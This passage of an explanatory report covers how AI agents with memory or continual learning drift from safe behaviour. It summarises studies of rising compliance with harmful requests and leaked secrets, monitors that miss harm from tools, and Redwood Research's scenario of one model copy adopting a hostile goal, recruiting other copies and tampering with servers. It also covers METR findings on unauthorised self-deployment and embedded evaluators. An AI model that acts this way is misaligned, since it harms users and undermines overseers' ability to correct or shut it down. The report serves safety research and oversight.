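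Developers could reduce both problems by changing how systems learn. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest update rules that shrink small differences instead of amplifying them, and limits that stop an agent from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable. They leave open whether any general-purpose system can avoid both problems entirely.

### Why months of memory are hard to fake

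A simulation also needs realistic memories. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that evaluators may be able to generate a memory store as large as a real one but will struggle to reproduce its chains of cause and effect. For example, a real agent might avoid a tool in April because of a failure in January that a colleague explained in March. Building an equivalent history before release could take months.

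Al-Tawaha and colleagues used both artificial and real histories. Language models wrote about 4,000 interactions for an assistant at a medical practice and another 4,000 for one at a university registrar's office. A third assistant worked through real emails from the energy company Enron. Memory caused unsafe replies less often with the real emails, but the rate still rose as the history grew, and the memory designs ranked in the same order. The lower rate may be due to the difference in subject rather than the use of real data. Still, the results suggest that artificial histories are better for comparing designs than for estimating how often a live system will reply unsafely.

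Evaluators can instead wait for real memories to form and test copies of them. The essay warns that this would take a lot of resources, and that companies may test without realistic memories and hope the results carry over. It expresses cautious optimism that such tests would be enough for agents that store what they learn as readable text and can change only within limits.

### Do agents become less safe with experience?

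Four studies since September 2025 have measured how safety behaviour changes as agents accumulate experience. In the earliest, *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a coding agent worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarised its experience as strategies. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. Adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the rate of successful harmful outputs from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

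Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%. Repairing changes to the weights was harder. A small model that had trained itself on its own coding tasks scored 59.5% on a safety test, and extra safety training raised the score only to 62.75%, still below its original level.

The strategies also made the agent's prompt longer, which could itself have weakened its refusals. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this explanation. Their agents gained experience only from harmless tasks and then received harmful requests. In a control condition, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. These are the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded on a test of web-browsing agents:

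| Model | Before experience | With experience | Same length, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Prompt length therefore explains little of the rise. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of it to the content of the memories, which describe how to get things done and include almost nothing about when to stop. None of their seven models regained its original level of safety as experience accumulated, and in runs of more than 800 steps safety kept declining. Storing examples of refusals helped, but the agents then refused more harmless requests.

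Some of the rise reflects skill rather than willingness. In household tasks, between 18% and 39% of the changes from safe to unsafe happened mainly because the agent had learned the right output format from experience and could now complete actions it had previously failed at. An evaluator who counted only refusals would miss these changes.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues had to separate the effects of memory from other causes of unsafe replies. Enron's emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse, and unsafe replies accumulated even for an assistant with no memory. The researchers therefore froze a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested the assistant with each copy on the same 40 requests. They attributed an unsafe reply to memory only if the matching reply without memory was safe and the unsafe content came from stored material.

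With the artificial histories, memory designs that searched widely through past material had rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that favoured recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The researchers chose requests that were likely to cause trouble, so ordinary users would see lower rates. In a separate test with developer tools, agents exposed passwords and similar secrets more often as unrelated routine notes filled their memory, and no agent flagged the problem.

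A study's main result can exaggerate an effect when researchers search for failures. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that personal assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests after updating their own instructions, memory or tools, while matching assistants that had not changed failed none. But the researchers had refined the tests to find this contrast. Across all the candidate tests they generated, the changed assistants failed 32% and the unchanged ones 24%. This difference of eight percentage points is more informative, although it also comes from a search for failures.

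The studies found the same direction of change across many models and kinds of memory, which is good evidence that harmless experience can weaken safety behaviour. They don't show how fast this happens in a commercial product. Most of the models are older than today's best, and the failures mainly involve privacy, unsafe actions or compliance with harmful requests rather than a newly acquired dangerous skill.

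### Checks on a live system

To act on such changes, an operator must know what the system learned and when. A useful log links every change in the notes, tools or weights to the episode that caused it. In the refund experiment, the researchers used logs to find the conversation where the agent had learned its bad habit. An operator with the same records could restore the memory, and anything made from it, to its state at round 50, but this wouldn't undo refunds already paid.

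A drift limit triggers a retest when a system moves too far from its tested state. To set one, the operator needs to know how much the system normally varies. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends running the system repeatedly on the same task with the same model, tools and starting memory. The spread of results shows how much the system varies when it has learned nothing, and the operator sets the limit outside that range.

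*Recursive Governance* (2026) tested a limit of this kind on 17 simulated agents. The monitor passed all ten unchanged agents and flagged all seven that the researchers had altered. But the alterations were large, moving the agents to between 3.3 and 8.3 times the limit. Gradual learning would be much harder to distinguish from chance variation.

Checks on behaviour can also miss damage that has not yet surfaced. For systems that learn by updating their weights, Barez suggests monitoring whether the internal mechanisms that produce refusals still work. Researchers don't yet have mature methods for tracking these mechanisms as a model changes.

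An automatic pause needs a reliable trigger. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks an agent's retrieved memories before the agent replies. If the memories look risky, the system can remove them, answer without memory or send the request for checking. The monitor caught 97.0% of the unsafe cases in the medical setting and 98.4% in the university setting. Its published scores imply that about half of its warnings were correct in the medical setting and about 40% in the university setting. This many false alarms is acceptable if each one leads to a single reply without memory, but far too many if each one stops a business's agents.

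Monitoring an agent's written reasoning can miss harm caused by the agent's tools or skill files. A monitor that Das and colleagues built stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 54.8% of the harmful outputs that came from a faulty tool or skill file, because the reasoning could show no sign of the problem. In one case, an assistant had written a tool that removed private details only when asked to.

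| Check | What it needs | Current use |
|---|---|---|
| Log of what the system learned | A dated record that links each change to its cause | Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps every version of a memory |
| Drift limit | A measure of behaviour and its normal range | Tests on simulated agents |
| Tests on copies of live memories | Frozen copies, a fixed set of tests and permission to use private data | Research studies; Cursor tests new weights before each release |
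| Rollback | Earlier saved states and a way to find everything made from a bad lesson | Anthropic's service lets developers recover earlier versions of a memory |
| Automatic pause | A trigger that misses little, and a safe way to keep working without memory | Research prototypes |

The tools in commercial use are general-purpose. No developer appears to have announced a programme that regularly tests copies of its users' memories for dangerous capabilities. Privacy is one obstacle, since those memories contain users' work and personal details. Operators could start by testing copies from staff accounts and from the accounts of customers who agree to take part.

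### Misalignment that spreads between copies

Learning can also spread harmful goals from one copy of a system to others. Developers publish risk reports that assess, among other things, whether a model pursues goals they didn't intend (misalignment). Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that these reports rely too much on tests run before deployment.

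Redwood Research is concerned about a scenario in which a model starts out largely benign, but one copy receives an unusually ambitious real-world task and adopts a dangerous long-term goal to do the task well. This behaviour is rare and depends on conditions that only real work provides, so it never appeared in testing. The copy then has a reason to recruit other copies, which it could do through shared code, memory files or standing instructions. A more capable copy might tamper with the servers that run the model.

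This route may require less skill than hiding bad intentions throughout training, since the model has nothing to hide when the developer tests it. Redwood Research considered it the most plausible near-term way for a whole deployment to become consistently hostile, but quite unlikely with the models of the time, which were poor at stealth and long-term planning.

Evidence exists for parts of this scenario, but nobody has documented the full chain, from one copy's new goal to its deliberate spread. For a period, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, and Redwood Research treats this as an odd trait spreading through public posts. The OpenAI agents that set up a shared message board during a cyber evaluation passed exploits to one another, though not goals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta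 and OpenAI could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down. METR expected that limit to weaken within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

According to Redwood Research, only the risk report for Anthropic's Claude Mythos explicitly discussed this kind of spread, among the company documents it examined. The others included those for Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic argued that Mythos was not careful or strategic enough to spread misalignment without someone noticing fairly quickly. Redwood Research largely agreed, but objected that the report left the subject out of its overall risk assessment. It asked Anthropic to treat spread as a separate risk pathway and to assess whether the model's motivations would stay stable during deployment.

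Redwood Research considers the absence of spreading misalignment in earlier models to be weak evidence that a slightly better model won't spread it, because the abilities that would make spread possible improve with each model. The same objection would apply to a claim that memory is safe because previous agents learned nothing dangerous. A risk report could use the same evidence to address both risks, by testing copies of shared memories for new skills and new goals.

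### Evaluators inside the companies

Checks after release are more useful if someone other than the developer can see the results. Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that a one-off audit gives regulators little information about a system that keeps learning, and that auditors would need continuing access to see what it learns from and how it changes. Two companies began giving outsiders longer access in autumn 2026.

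Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company cannot veto publication of their analysis. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

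Anthropic redacted a great deal from METR's November assessment of research at the company. METR had the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they can't check the conclusions themselves.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors, including when OpenAI uses the models internally. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot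 with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

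Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for evaluators to be present during development. It argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that these risks depend on the company's monitoring as well as on the model. A test of the final version would miss both the period of internal use and the company's monitoring.

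The same argument applies to learning. Four months is long enough to watch an internal agent's notes accumulate, but six weeks may be too short. Apollo's stated questions are about subversion, and Transluce's are about the quality of alignment tests. Neither pilot sets out to measure dangerous skills that agents gain from stored experience. To measure those skills, an embedded team would need permission to copy live memory stores, run its own tests on them at regular intervals, and publish how the results change over time.

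### A comparison with medical software

US medical regulation already has a way to approve software that will change. A manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a device. The plan lists the intended changes, describes how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

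Suppose a program marks possible tumours on scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners, but release a new version to hospitals only if it still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of test images. Extending the program to a different disease would need a separate review.

This works because the program does one job and the manufacturer decides when to change it. A general-purpose agent may learn from anything its users do, so its developer can't list the changes in advance. Each user's copy changes differently, and a new note can affect the next answer before anyone has tested the change. Patients have no reason to push a tumour detector into a dangerous state, but attackers would try to do that to an agent. A device maker also needs the FDA's permission, while the US government's tests of advanced AI models are voluntary.

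Pacchiardi and colleagues note that medical device researchers have already called for monitoring after approval and for standardised tests while a device learns, but doubt that anyone could test a general-purpose system so thoroughly at every step.

A change plan could still work for a memory store that many agents share. The plan would specify which kinds of lessons agents may add, which tests an updated copy of the store must pass before other agents can read it, and which result would make the operator restore the previous version. Each batch of lessons would then be tested before release, like a new version of the tumour detector. The plan would not cover private memories, because they change as soon as the agent writes to them.
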